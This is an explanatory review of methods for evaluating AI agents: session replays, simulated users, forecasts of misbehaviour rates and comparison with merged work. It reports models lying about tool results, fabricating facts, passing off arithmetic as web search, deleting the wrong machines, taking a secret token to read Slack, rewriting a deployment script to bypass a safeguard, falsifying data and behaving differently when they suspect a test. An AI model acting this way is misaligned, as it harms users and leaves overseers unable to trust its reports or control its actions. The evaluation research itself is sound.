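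People from four countries also attempted 18 of the shopping tasks with the agent. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with simulated users, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. Part of this pattern may be chance, because only five simulated runs determined each task's difficulty, and if the agent failed all five through bad luck, it would tend to do better on a retry. The agent succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), and the simulations were less accurate for the second group.

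A simulator trained on one person's messages can sound much more like that person than a model given only a prompt. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five volunteers, using part of a collection of about 1,000 messages per person. When a judge compared a real message with a simulated one, it picked the simulated one as real 56% of the time on average, compared with 18% for the prompted model. But the judge saw each message after a recorded history, so this test doesn't show that the model would react to a new agent as the person would. Most developers will also have far fewer than 1,000 messages from any one user.

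The studies that compared simulated users with real people concern shopping, air travel or role-play, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding. The participants were also acting out instructions rather than fixing a real bug under a deadline. A developer can get more relevant evidence by replaying the recorded sessions with the original agent and the simulated user. If 70% of the recorded sessions ended in a merged fix and 85% of the simulated ones end with the simulated user accepting the fix, the simulator probably accepts fixes too readily. Subtracting 15 points from the candidate's result would be risky, though, because a candidate that asks more questions depends more on the simulator's answers.

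### Does the rest of the conversation matter?

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their single-turn method may not capture how the user and the model adapt to each other. They also report that simulating several turns in preliminary experiments brought no "meaningful improvements" to their estimates. This is weak evidence because they give no figures and don't describe the simulated users, but the result is plausible for the rates they wanted to forecast. For example, whether a model gives a hateful reply probably depends much more on what the user has just asked than on which model wrote the earlier replies.

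Their error analysis supports this. If the replay environment had matched real use perfectly, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, even though the prefixes came from GPT-5.2's conversations. That error is still sizeable, since the actual rate for a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 responses could be 4 or 25. The two models also belong to the same series, and the researchers caution that their results don't show that forecasts would be accurate for a model with radically new abilities.

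The lack of improvement could mean that later turns matter little for these behaviours. It could also mean that later turns matter, but the simulated users introduced about as much error as they removed. The second explanation is plausible because simulators have imitated customers poorly.

A practitioner's blog post, tianpan.co's *Shadow Replay Punishes the Model That Would Have Changed the Conversation*, argues that a replay gives higher scores to a new model that behaves like the old one. It describes a team whose new model won only 47% of replay comparisons with the old one, although the vendor's own tests had ranked it clearly higher. The post attributes this result to the recorded user messages, which responded to the old model's replies. It also argues that any multi-turn replay that diverges at the first turn is a one-turn test with added noise.

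The anecdote proves little, since the post gives no data and the vendor's tests may have been wrong. The argument is sound for replays that continue with recorded messages, and the invalid questions that Li, Gao and colleagues found in such replays confirm it. But "noise" is too strong a word, because these replays ranked their four systems more accurately than the standard test did.

The objection applies less to OpenAI's method, which never treats a recorded user reply as a response to the candidate's message. But single-turn replay can still undervalue a candidate that improves the conversation. Suppose the candidate ends its first turn with a precise question about date formats, while the current agent, rerun from the same request, ends its first turn with a quick fix that happens to pass the tests. A grader that rewards completed work will score the fix higher, even if asking the question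 would have saved the programmer from a second bug a week later. A grader that compares each reply with the work the user accepted may also favour the old agent.

Single-turn replay is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how often replies contain a particular fault, such as a false claim about tests, but a poor way to decide whether users will finish more of their work with the new agent. Simulated users can help compare how much work users would finish with many versions of the agent, but Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds.

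## How well have replays predicted behaviour after launch?

A developer can check a replay's forecast by grading real responses after launch. Williams and colleagues did this for three OpenAI releases. When the rate of a behaviour changed a lot, their replays usually predicted correctly whether it rose or fell. But on average, their forecast for the newest model was no better than assuming that it would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

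### The forecasting study

The study uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For each release, the new model wrote one fresh reply to conversations users had with its predecessor. The researchers made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in retrospect. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecast before looking at the outcome, which makes it the fairest test.

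The study tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as extremism or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to work in the background or to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, graded the replies using a fixed prompt for each behaviour. After the release of GPT-5.4, the same grader labelled real replies from 12 to 26 March 2026.

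The study's main measure of accuracy is the symmetric multiplicative error, which is the larger of two rates divided by the smaller:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. The error is 2 if the forecast is 10 cases and the outcome is 20, or the reverse. A ratio makes sense because GPT-5.4's rates ranged from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000 responses. Five extra cases per 100,000 would barely change the rate of the most common behaviour but would more than triple that of the rarest. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers calculated the rate for *K* cases in *N* responses as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1).

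They compared the replay with two cheaper ways of forecasting. One assumes that each behaviour will stay at the previous model's rate. The other starts from OpenAI's challenging prompts, which cover nine of the harmful-content categories. For each category, the researchers took the three earlier models and fitted a line relating *x*, the share of unsafe replies to the challenging prompts, to *q*, the rate in real use:

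log *q* = α log *x* + β

They then put GPT-5.4's score into the equation, which was fitted to only three points and so could be badly wrong. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the challenging prompts on non-violent crime, so the equation predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

### Large changes and small ones

Before a release, a developer mostly wants to know what will get worse. Williams and colleagues list 27 changes in harmful content, nine for each release, for which they had predictions from both the replay and the challenging prompts.

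| Size of the actual change | Replay had the right direction | Challenging prompts had the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5× | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

For large changes, the replay did much better than the challenging prompts. Part of its lead comes from extremism, where no model failed any of the challenging prompts, so that method predicted no change all three times and was wrong each time. Without extremism, the replay was right 9 times out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 times out of 10. For small changes, neither method did much better than chance.

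The 92% success rate on large changes is less useful than it sounds, because before launch a developer sees only the forecast and can't know which changes will be large. Going by the rounded rates in the paper, the replay predicted a change of at least 1.5× in 12 of the 27 cases. The direction was right in ten of those 12, and the actual change was also at least 1.5× in seven. The replay would still be useful as a warning, but it would have missed six other large changes, nearly half the total.

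For GPT-5.4, the replay forecast the rates themselves only slightly better than the previous model's rates did. The published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for the previous model's rates, and the median errors were just under 1.5× and just over 1.5×. Over all 60 combinations of behaviour and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI puts the median error at 1.5×. That correlation is high partly because some behaviours are always far more common than others. Anyone who knew the old rates would also have predicted that fabricated facts would outnumber extremist replies.

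The formal test agrees. It scores each forecast by how improbable it makes the observed number of cases, using the binomial negative log-likelihood:

loss = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Here *p* is the forecast rate, and *K* is the number of cases in *N* real responses. A lower loss is better. The replay had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher than that of the previous rates. The *p*-value was 0.66, so the test gives no evidence that replay is more accurate.

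Williams and colleagues reply that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favours a method that assumes no change. The replay's error was smaller than that method's for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, and for three of the nine that changed less.

This defence is only partly convincing. A forecast of no change is bound to do badly when the test covers the behaviours that changed most. But such a forecast can never warn a developer of a change, and developers run replays mainly to get that warning. A sensible way to combine the two is to assume the old rate will hold unless the replay shows a large shift.

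### Three forecasts for GPT-5.4

Three of the 20 behaviours account for more than 90% of the difference in total loss between the replay and the previous rates. All rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use | Error of the forecast | Error if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
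| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

Lying about tools means misreporting what a tool returned, or inventing a result. For example, the coding agent might tell the programmer that a failed test run had passed. The rate of this behaviour tripled with GPT-5.4. The replay predicted the rise almost exactly, while a forecast based on the old rate would have missed it.

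A fabricated fact is a statement that the model presents as true even though its own reasoning indicates otherwise. The forecast rate of fabricated facts was less than half the old rate, but the actual rate rose modestly.

The third forecast was worse. The replay suggested that calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic in the browser and presents it as a web search, had almost disappeared, but after launch it became three times as common. Williams and colleagues say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

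The scoring rule gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones. The replay cut the error for extremism from about 5× to 3.5×, but the resulting gain in the formal test was only about a seventieth of the gain for lying about tools. A developer who cares most about rare, severe behaviour should therefore check the individual forecasts as well as the overall result.

### What the researchers fixed in advance

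Williams and colleagues filed their predictions and statistical tests for GPT-5.4 with a public registry on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, to guard against choosing a flattering analysis afterwards. After the release, they made the replay environment more realistic and filed new predictions on 20 April, keeping the same categories, measurement period and tests. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April.

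After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. One was a bug in the code behind the challenging-prompts forecasts, and fixing it made that method more accurate. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This error had made GPT-5.2's rate look like a poor predictor of GPT-5.4's, which was 322 per 100,000, but the correct rate predicted it better than the replay did.

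| Version of the analysis | When | *p*-value against the previous rates | *p*-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts | Before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts | After release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected analysis | Outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The *p*-values come from a sign-flip test. The difference between the two methods in each of the nine categories can be kept or reversed, which gives 512 combinations. The researchers calculate the average difference for each combination and count how many favour the replay at least as strongly as the real result. In the corrected analysis, 24 of the 512 did, giving a *p*-value of 0.047.

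That is just below the usual 5% threshold, but Williams and colleagues say the result is not confirmatory, because they made the final corrections after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections counted against their own method, so there is little reason to suspect that they steered the result. However, about 97% of the remaining advantage comes from only three categories, which are sexual content, non-violent crime and extremism. In the last two, zeros in the challenging-prompts scores made the line harder to fit.

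The revised forecasts are a fair test of how well the improved replay works. They are weaker evidence on whether replay could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, because only the forecasts of 6 March existed by then, and those didn't clearly beat either alternative. In its account for general readers, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" and doesn't mention the revision.

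### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues used a same-agent replay to separate errors caused by the replay environment from errors caused by older conversations. Write 5.4 → 5.2 for GPT-5.4 completing GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast, and 5.4 → 5.4 for GPT-5.4 completing its own. For each behaviour, the ratio of forecast to outcome is a product of two ratios:

*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)]

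The first bracket measures the effect of the environment, and the second the effect of the older conversations. The two effects can offset each other. If the environment halves the rate of some behaviour and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be right by luck and may be wrong for the next model.

Older conversations alone never produced an error of more than about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for most of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own conversations, it showed the behaviour in at most about four of every 100,000 replies, compared with 35 in real use, so something about the replay reduced the rate at least eightfold. The researchers didn't identify the cause for this behaviour, though their main suspect in general is the separate sampling pipeline.

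This is fairly good news, because a developer can repair a replay environment but can't control what people will ask next month. It also suggests a way to correct the prediction before launch. The developer runs both the current agent and the candidate through the replays, then multiplies the current agent's real rate by the ratio of the candidate's replay rate to the current agent's. Any distortion that affects both agents equally cancels out.

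This correction helps for harassment. The raw forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5 cases per 100,000, well below the actual 63.4. The replay also gave too low a rate for GPT-5.2, at 37.6 compared with 56.0 in real use. Multiplying 56.0 by 36.5/37.6 gives a corrected forecast of 54.4, which cuts the error from 1.7× to 1.2×. For non-violent crime, the correction makes the forecast worse, changing it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the actual rate was 11.4.

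### Finding a behaviour nobody was looking for

All these forecasts concern behaviours that someone had already thought to count. Calculator hacking wasn't one of them when GPT-5.1 came out. It appeared with that model, at a higher rate than any other misbehaviour rate OpenAI compared across the GPT-5 series.

Williams and colleagues later had GPT-5.1 complete GPT-5's conversations and ran their automated audit on the results. The audit found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have discovered it through a replay before the launch, though the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit. The audit found no new type of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations, as the researchers had predicted.

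Replay could reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 yet underestimate it 21-fold in GPT-5.4 because finding a behaviour requires less realism than forecasting its rate. An audit needs only enough cases for a pattern to stand out, and a very common behaviour can appear even when the replay imitates ChatGPT poorly. To forecast the rate, the model has to use its browser as often, and in the same way, as it does in the real product.

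### The same grader before and after launch

GPT-5 Thinking graded both the forecasts and the outcomes, so it could make the same mistake both times.

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses, and the grader catches all 10 but wrongly flags 20 others. It therefore flags 30 in both the replay and the real traffic. The forecast has an error of 1, meaning a perfect match, even though the true rate is a third of the forecast. If the behaviour doubles to 20 cases in the next model and the grader still wrongly flags 20 others, it will flag 40 in total, and the measured rate will rise by only a third.

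Fabricated facts may be a real example of this. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations caused false positives in that category, perhaps more for one model than another. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that the grader for fabricated facts has relatively low precision, meaning that a relatively large share of its flags are wrong. Some of GPT-5.4's 322 cases per 100,000, and some of the 127 in the forecast, may therefore have been honest replies.

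Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, and describe the resulting rates as outputs of a fixed but possibly imperfect measurement. Reviewers can check a sample of flagged replies to see how many were flagged correctly, but counting the cases a grader missed is much harder. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a reviewer who reads 10,000 unflagged replies should expect to find at most one case.

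### Replays in system cards

OpenAI began using replays in its releases while still developing the method. For the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, it replayed GPT-5.4's ChatGPT conversations and estimated, for example, that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies might break its harassment policy. This rate includes replies that other safeguards would block before a user saw them. OpenAI called the pipeline "still experimental" and said its estimates sometimes had significant biases.

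The card also reports a replay of coding work by OpenAI's own staff. A prompted model rated the severity of misaligned actions from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 scored slightly worse than GPT-5.4 in several categories, almost entirely because of low-severity actions, and both models reached severity 3 in 0.01% of cases. OpenAI then grouped the flagged trajectories by situation and action, and people reviewed the groups. Some of the increase came from GPT-5.5 treating existing work as its own, or making changes when the user had only asked a question. A developer can act on findings like these even if the measured rates are somewhat off.

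A count of severe flags depends on how well the monitor recognises severe behaviour. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had rated at severity 3, and the monitor rated them 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. To imitate misbehaviour that nobody had foreseen, OpenAI then removed each transcript's category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of severity-3 cases at 2 or higher, but it gave fewer than half a 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they could easily miss a new kind of severe behaviour.

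By the GPT-5.6 card of July, OpenAI was comparing replays of two models, which removes distortions common to both. It had GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, complete GPT-5.5's ChatGPT conversations. The replay predicted about as much harmful content overall as for GPT-5.5, but more sexual content (0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%) and fewer poor responses on mental health (0.02%, down from 0.03%). It also predicted about 30% fewer false claims of completed work. OpenAI tested differences at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of comparisons, so about two in every 20 unchanged behaviours would appear to change by chance.

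Same-agent replays suggest that the environment had improved, at least for harmful content. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was 1.2× for harmful content, and most of the gaps were small enough to be due to chance. For dishonesty and other misalignment, the median was 1.5×, and several gaps were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI also reports that the replay of Sol showed no calculator hacking, but this is less reassuring because an earlier version of the replay missed most of the calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.

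These figures test the environment, which is only part of a forecast. Nobody could fairly check the whole GPT-5.5 forecast against later behaviour, because OpenAI's pipeline changes had made the old estimates and the new measurements incomparable. OpenAI promised to make such checks a priority for later cards. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping a working copy of the old pipeline until the check is done.

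The GPT-5.6 card includes one comparison with live use. In the replay of internal coding work, Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI says it saw increases of similar magnitude when it monitored Sol's real work inside the company. In one real case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others, shut down their running processes and deleted working files. The comparison suggests that replay can predict behaviour in agent work, not only in chat, but OpenAI gives no rates for the live traffic. Some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of Sol, so they were closer to its real work than sessions with an older model would have been.

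### Did GPT-6 Astra behave better?

The most prominent claim based on a replay so far concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's launch-day *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of its evidence is that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

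Astra had 34 tasks with severe flags, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. If the counts are treated as independent, the 95% range is roughly 30% to 69% fewer. Less serious flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. In a later replay of 50,319 tasks, the improvement was smaller for GPT-6 Sol, a model in the same family as Astra, which had 42 severe flags compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one severe case OpenAI describes, a user asked Astra to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, a user wanted an emergency change deployed from unreviewed code. A safeguard blocked this, so Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception.

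Fewer flags may not mean better alignment, because Astra may have behaved well because it suspected a test. Its written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI left out every task where either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

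That answers the objection for suspicions that Astra writes down, but it can't rule out any that Astra keeps out of its reasoning. OpenAI's tests show that Astra has unusual control over what it writes there. In one comparison of reasoning passages of similar length, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information.

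This affects the flags directly, because the monitor relies on the model's reasoning to decide what counts as misaligned. If Astra overstates its confidence and its reasoning shows no doubt, the monitor may not flag it. The fall in flags for deception and concealed uncertainty could therefore partly reflect less revealing reasoning. Severe actions are harder to hide, since a command that deletes cloud data appears in the record whatever the model was thinking. But even among visible actions, flags for sending out data went down while flags for searching for credentials went up.

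OpenAI has answers to some of these concerns. Astra evaded monitors mainly when testers told it to, and OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Reasoning about graders and oversight was almost equally common in the replays and in real use. OpenAI also makes a narrower claim in the full card than in the launch summary, treating the replay mainly as evidence about internal use.

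Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined Astra before its release. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also behaved better than Sol in the replay. But Apollo found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Because of this awareness, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction.

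The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests that were very hard to solve, with internet access apparently left on by accident. When Astra wasn't told whether the internet was off limits, it went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. In some runs it invented identities to win the trust of open-source developers so that they would accept malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. The institute cautions that Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and that the effect of this on the results isn't yet known.

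These attacks are consistent with the replay results. An employee's ordinary coding task rarely involves an impossible hacking problem and an open connection, so a model could halve its misbehaviour in everyday work and still act dangerously in that situation. The replay is good evidence that Astra does fewer things the monitor flags as seriously wrong on tasks like those of OpenAI's staff, but much weaker evidence that Astra is better aligned in general.

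OpenAI could test the narrower claim, because it now monitors all of Astra's tool use inside the company. It would need to run the same version of the monitor on live sessions and publish the rates beside the replay's 0.063% for Astra and 0.135% for Sol. Outsiders can't repeat the test without the private sessions. Williams and colleagues encourage other laboratories to measure how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour, which would also show whether the method works beyond one company's models.

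## How is new output compared with work that people accepted?

Developers also need to judge the quality of a candidate's ordinary work, which a forecast of misbehaviour rates doesn't measure. Many recorded sessions include work that could serve as a standard, such as an answer the user approved or a fix the programmer merged. This baseline is attractive because the person who asked for the work has already judged it. But people accept poor work and reject good work for many reasons, and a good candidate will often produce something different from what they accepted.

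### What acceptance does and doesn't show

The most direct signal is a rating or an approval. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied sessions with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They warn that a rating can reflect a surface impression or an accidental click, and that users may discover a bug only later. Users also rarely rate anything. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, instead uses a language model to read the user's next message. A user who moves on to the next feature was probably satisfied, while one who pastes in an error report was not. This method covers more sessions, but it misses users who give up and leave without sending another message.

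A merged pull request, a proposed change that someone has accepted into a project's code, is a firmer commitment, but relying on it can still mean crediting the wrong work. Wang and colleagues point out that several conversations may contribute to one pull request, and that users may undo the agent's changes or add their own before merging. If the programmer had discarded the agent's edit, fixed the date parser himself and merged the result, the pull request would still be recorded as merged.

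Some merges can't have involved much checking. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared pull requests meant to make software faster. Projects merged 57% of those from agents and 65% of those from people. Among merged requests, the median time to merge was about 1.8 minutes for agents and 2.65 hours for people. Two minutes is hardly enough time to read a change, let alone measure its speed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found no association between whether an agent's performance fix included a test and whether the project merged it. The project's earlier merge rate and the agent's track record predicted merging better than any group of features describing the fix.

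Rejection is as ambiguous a sign of quality as acceptance. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes from five coding agents. Unmerged fixes often failed tests or were incomplete, but workflow and timing problems were also common. For example, a maintainer may close a good fix because a colleague's arrived first.

Wang and colleagues also use a finer measure, code survival. They divide each session into segments, each running from a user's message to the point where the agent declares the work finished. They then trace the agent's commits to the segments that produced them. For a segment *s*,

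survival(*s*) = Σ lines_in_final(*c*) / Σ lines_total(*c*)

where both sums run over the commits *c* from that segment. The bottom counts the lines those commits added or modified, and the top counts how many of these remain in the final merged change. Suppose the agent changes 12 lines of the date parser in one commit and adds 8 lines of tests in another. The programmer rewrites 5 of the parser lines before merging, so 15 of the 20 remain and survival is 0.75.

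Survival gives each segment its own credit, whereas a merge gives every contributing segment the same label, which is one reason Wang and colleagues prefer survival for training their critic. But the formula counts every line equally. If the agent gets the order of day and month wrong and the programmer corrects that single line, survival is 0.95 for a fix that didn't work. A fix that only deletes code has no lines to count. Most segments have neither label, because the researchers label a segment only when they can confidently tie a commit to it. Of about 152,000 segments, 4% had a survival label and 6% had a merge label.

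This measure of survival ends when the code is merged. Cursor's "Keep Rate" instead measures how much of the agent's code remains after fixed intervals, so it can reflect bugs that surface later. Over longer intervals, though, code is also more likely to be rewritten for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as being in a file that changes often. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests and found that a file's size and recent changes were better predictors of whether an agent's code would be modified than the code itself was.

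The choice of files can affect the results more than the choice of agent. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that the share of human-written lines that someone later modified rose from 30.1% to 50.3% when the count included vendored code, which a project has copied from elsewhere. The results also depend on the interval measured. Within the same projects, developers modified agents' lines later than people's on average, but in the first 14 days they changed 12.0% of the lines from Devin, an autonomous coding agent, compared with 9.6% of human lines.

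These signals all describe the recorded work. They can help the developer choose a standard, but comparing the new agent's output with that standard requires another method.

### Comparing a different fix with the accepted one

Suppose the programmer merged a one-line fix that replaced the date format `%m/%d/%Y` with `%d/%m/%Y`. The candidate instead deletes the hand-written parser and calls a library function with its day-first setting on. Both fixes turn 03/04/2026 into 3 April, and they are equally good for this firm's invoices.

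An exact text comparison finds almost nothing in common between the candidate's code and the accepted fix. A structural comparison ignores spacing and comments by turning each version into a tree of its operations, but the two trees still differ. Either method would record a regression. They are more useful for narrow questions, such as whether the candidate edited files it had no reason to touch, and for finding replays that match the accepted fix and so don't need grading.

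Running the tests that came with the accepted work avoids this problem, because tests check what the code does. As in SWE-bench Verified, the candidate's code has to pass the test that originally failed and keep passing the others. The candidate's library call meets both requirements.

The developer has to check accepted tests before relying on them. *Merged, Not Measured* examined performance fixes that came with tests, and for most of them, the merged tests also passed on the unfixed code, so passing didn't show that the code had been fixed. Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks*, guard against this by rerunning each test in a fresh environment on both the faulty and repaired versions. They keep a test only if it fails on the faulty version, passes on the repaired one, and the faulty change explains the failure. In one case from the monitoring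 program Checkmk, five tests ran on both versions and only one exposed the bug. Their system produced 172 usable cases from 522 candidates.

Shi and colleagues also note that a repair may work away from the root cause, for example by adding a guard further down the program. A grader that requires edits in the same place as the accepted fix would reject such repairs, even though they would pass a good test.

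Tests can still be too narrow. Suppose the merged fix had renamed the parsing function, and its test called the function by the new name. The candidate's code would fail because it kept the old name, even though the user never asked for a rename. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain (2026) says many public benchmarks penalise valid alternatives in this way, because real requests leave much unspecified. Epoch AI, a research organisation, once estimated that 5–10% of SWE-bench Verified's problems were flawed. Jain cites a later OpenAI audit that found faulty tests in nearly 60% of the problems that models had failed to solve.

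### Would maintainers merge code that passes the tests?

Tests can also be too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) provides the best evidence of how often this happens. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

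The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only about 68% of them. A perfect copy of accepted work would therefore have scored about 68%, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' test-passing fixes. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores. Some rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

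The maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes, but they rated about 85% of all the human fixes as at least four-fifths of the way to something they would merge, so much of the disagreement was over finishing touches. Anyone who uses a past merge as the correct answer should expect similar disagreement over borderline work.

METR's result doesn't measure how much of a current agent's work users would reject. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, and the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. Acceptance can be much higher when people guide the work. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites an earlier study in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, though it leaves open whether the quality lasts.

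In METR's study, maintainers looked at 31 failed fixes for 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one problem. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, possibly because OpenAI looked at problems that models kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely. Wrongly rejected fixes may therefore be rare among a model's failures in general but common among the few problems that a very good model still fails.

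For the date parser, a developer could supplement the tests with a rubric, a list of questions that a person or an LLM judge answers about each run. The questions might cover whether the candidate kept its changes to what the user requested, followed the project's conventions and reported its tests truthfully. A fix can meet all these criteria without resembling the merged one. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes an industrial agent that combines the methods in sequence. A repair must pass the test that originally failed, then satisfy a trained judge of quality, then pass a wider set of automated checks before it reaches a human reviewer.

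### Side-by-side judgement

A grader can also compare two runs and choose the better one. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) describe a system that does this every night for a commercial coding agent made by their company, Explyt. The system's 16 tasks come from interviews with programmers and anonymised summaries of real use, not from replays of recorded sessions. A language model plays the user twice in each task, once as a relaxed person and once as a mildly rude one, so each version of the agent produces 32 runs.

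Each run first goes through automatic checks, such as tests. GPT-5.4 then scores it on five dimensions: the end result, compliance with instructions, avoidable mistakes, use of tools, and how pleasant the agent was to work with. It also writes a review that cites evidence from the run. The overall quality index is the plain average of these five scores and the pass rate on the automatic checks.

Next, a judge compares each of the candidate's runs with the matching run from an earlier version, called the anchor. The judge adds up points for avoidable mistakes: 1 for a minor mistake, 3 for a medium one and 7 for a serious one, doubled if the agent repeats it. Suppose the candidate claims to have run tests that it never ran (7 points) and keeps retrying the same failed edit (3 × 2 = 6), while the anchor makes one minor mistake. The totals are 13 and 1, and a fixed table converts the difference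 of 12 into a score of 3 out of 5 in the anchor's favour. If the scores across all runs differ significantly, the system alerts the developers.

Judges may favour whichever run they read first, so Podivilov and colleagues tested the comparison in both orders. Write *s*(A, B) for the advantage of B when the judge sees A first. Then

effect = (*s*(A, B) − *s*(B, A)) / 2

residual = (*s*(A, B) + *s*(B, A)) / 2

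The effect is the part of the result due to the agents, and the residual is the part due to order. In two comparisons on five dimensions each, no residual exceeded 0.04, so order mattered little.

More worryingly, two sets of runs from the same model, GLM-5.1, differed on the end result with an effect of 0.20, more than half the 0.37 that separated the much stronger Opus 4.7 from Haiku 4.5. Luck or a difference in how the model was served could explain the gap. A developer who compares one run of the candidate with one run of the current agent could easily mistake such a gap for a regression.

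A judge can favor its own model family even when the agents' names are hidden. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 judge the same 157 comparisons between those two models. The judges disagreed on the winner in 23% of comparisons: each preferred its own family's agent in 18% and the other's in 5%. Pleasantness, the most subjective dimension, accounted for the largest share of this bias. Both judges still preferred GPT-5.5 on average.

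That 23% also limits how well the judges can agree with experts. Whenever two judges pick different winners, at least one differs from the expert, so on average they disagree with experts at least 11.5% of the time. The true rate could be much higher, because both judges may make the same mistake. Podivilov and colleagues report that in small, informal trials their judge agreed with human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other. They don't treat this as conclusive, and leave a proper study for later.

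There is better evidence that the overall score is stable. Five repeats with GLM-5.1 gave an average quality index of 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Individual results were much less stable, since 16 of the 32 runs passed their automatic checks in some repeats and failed in others.

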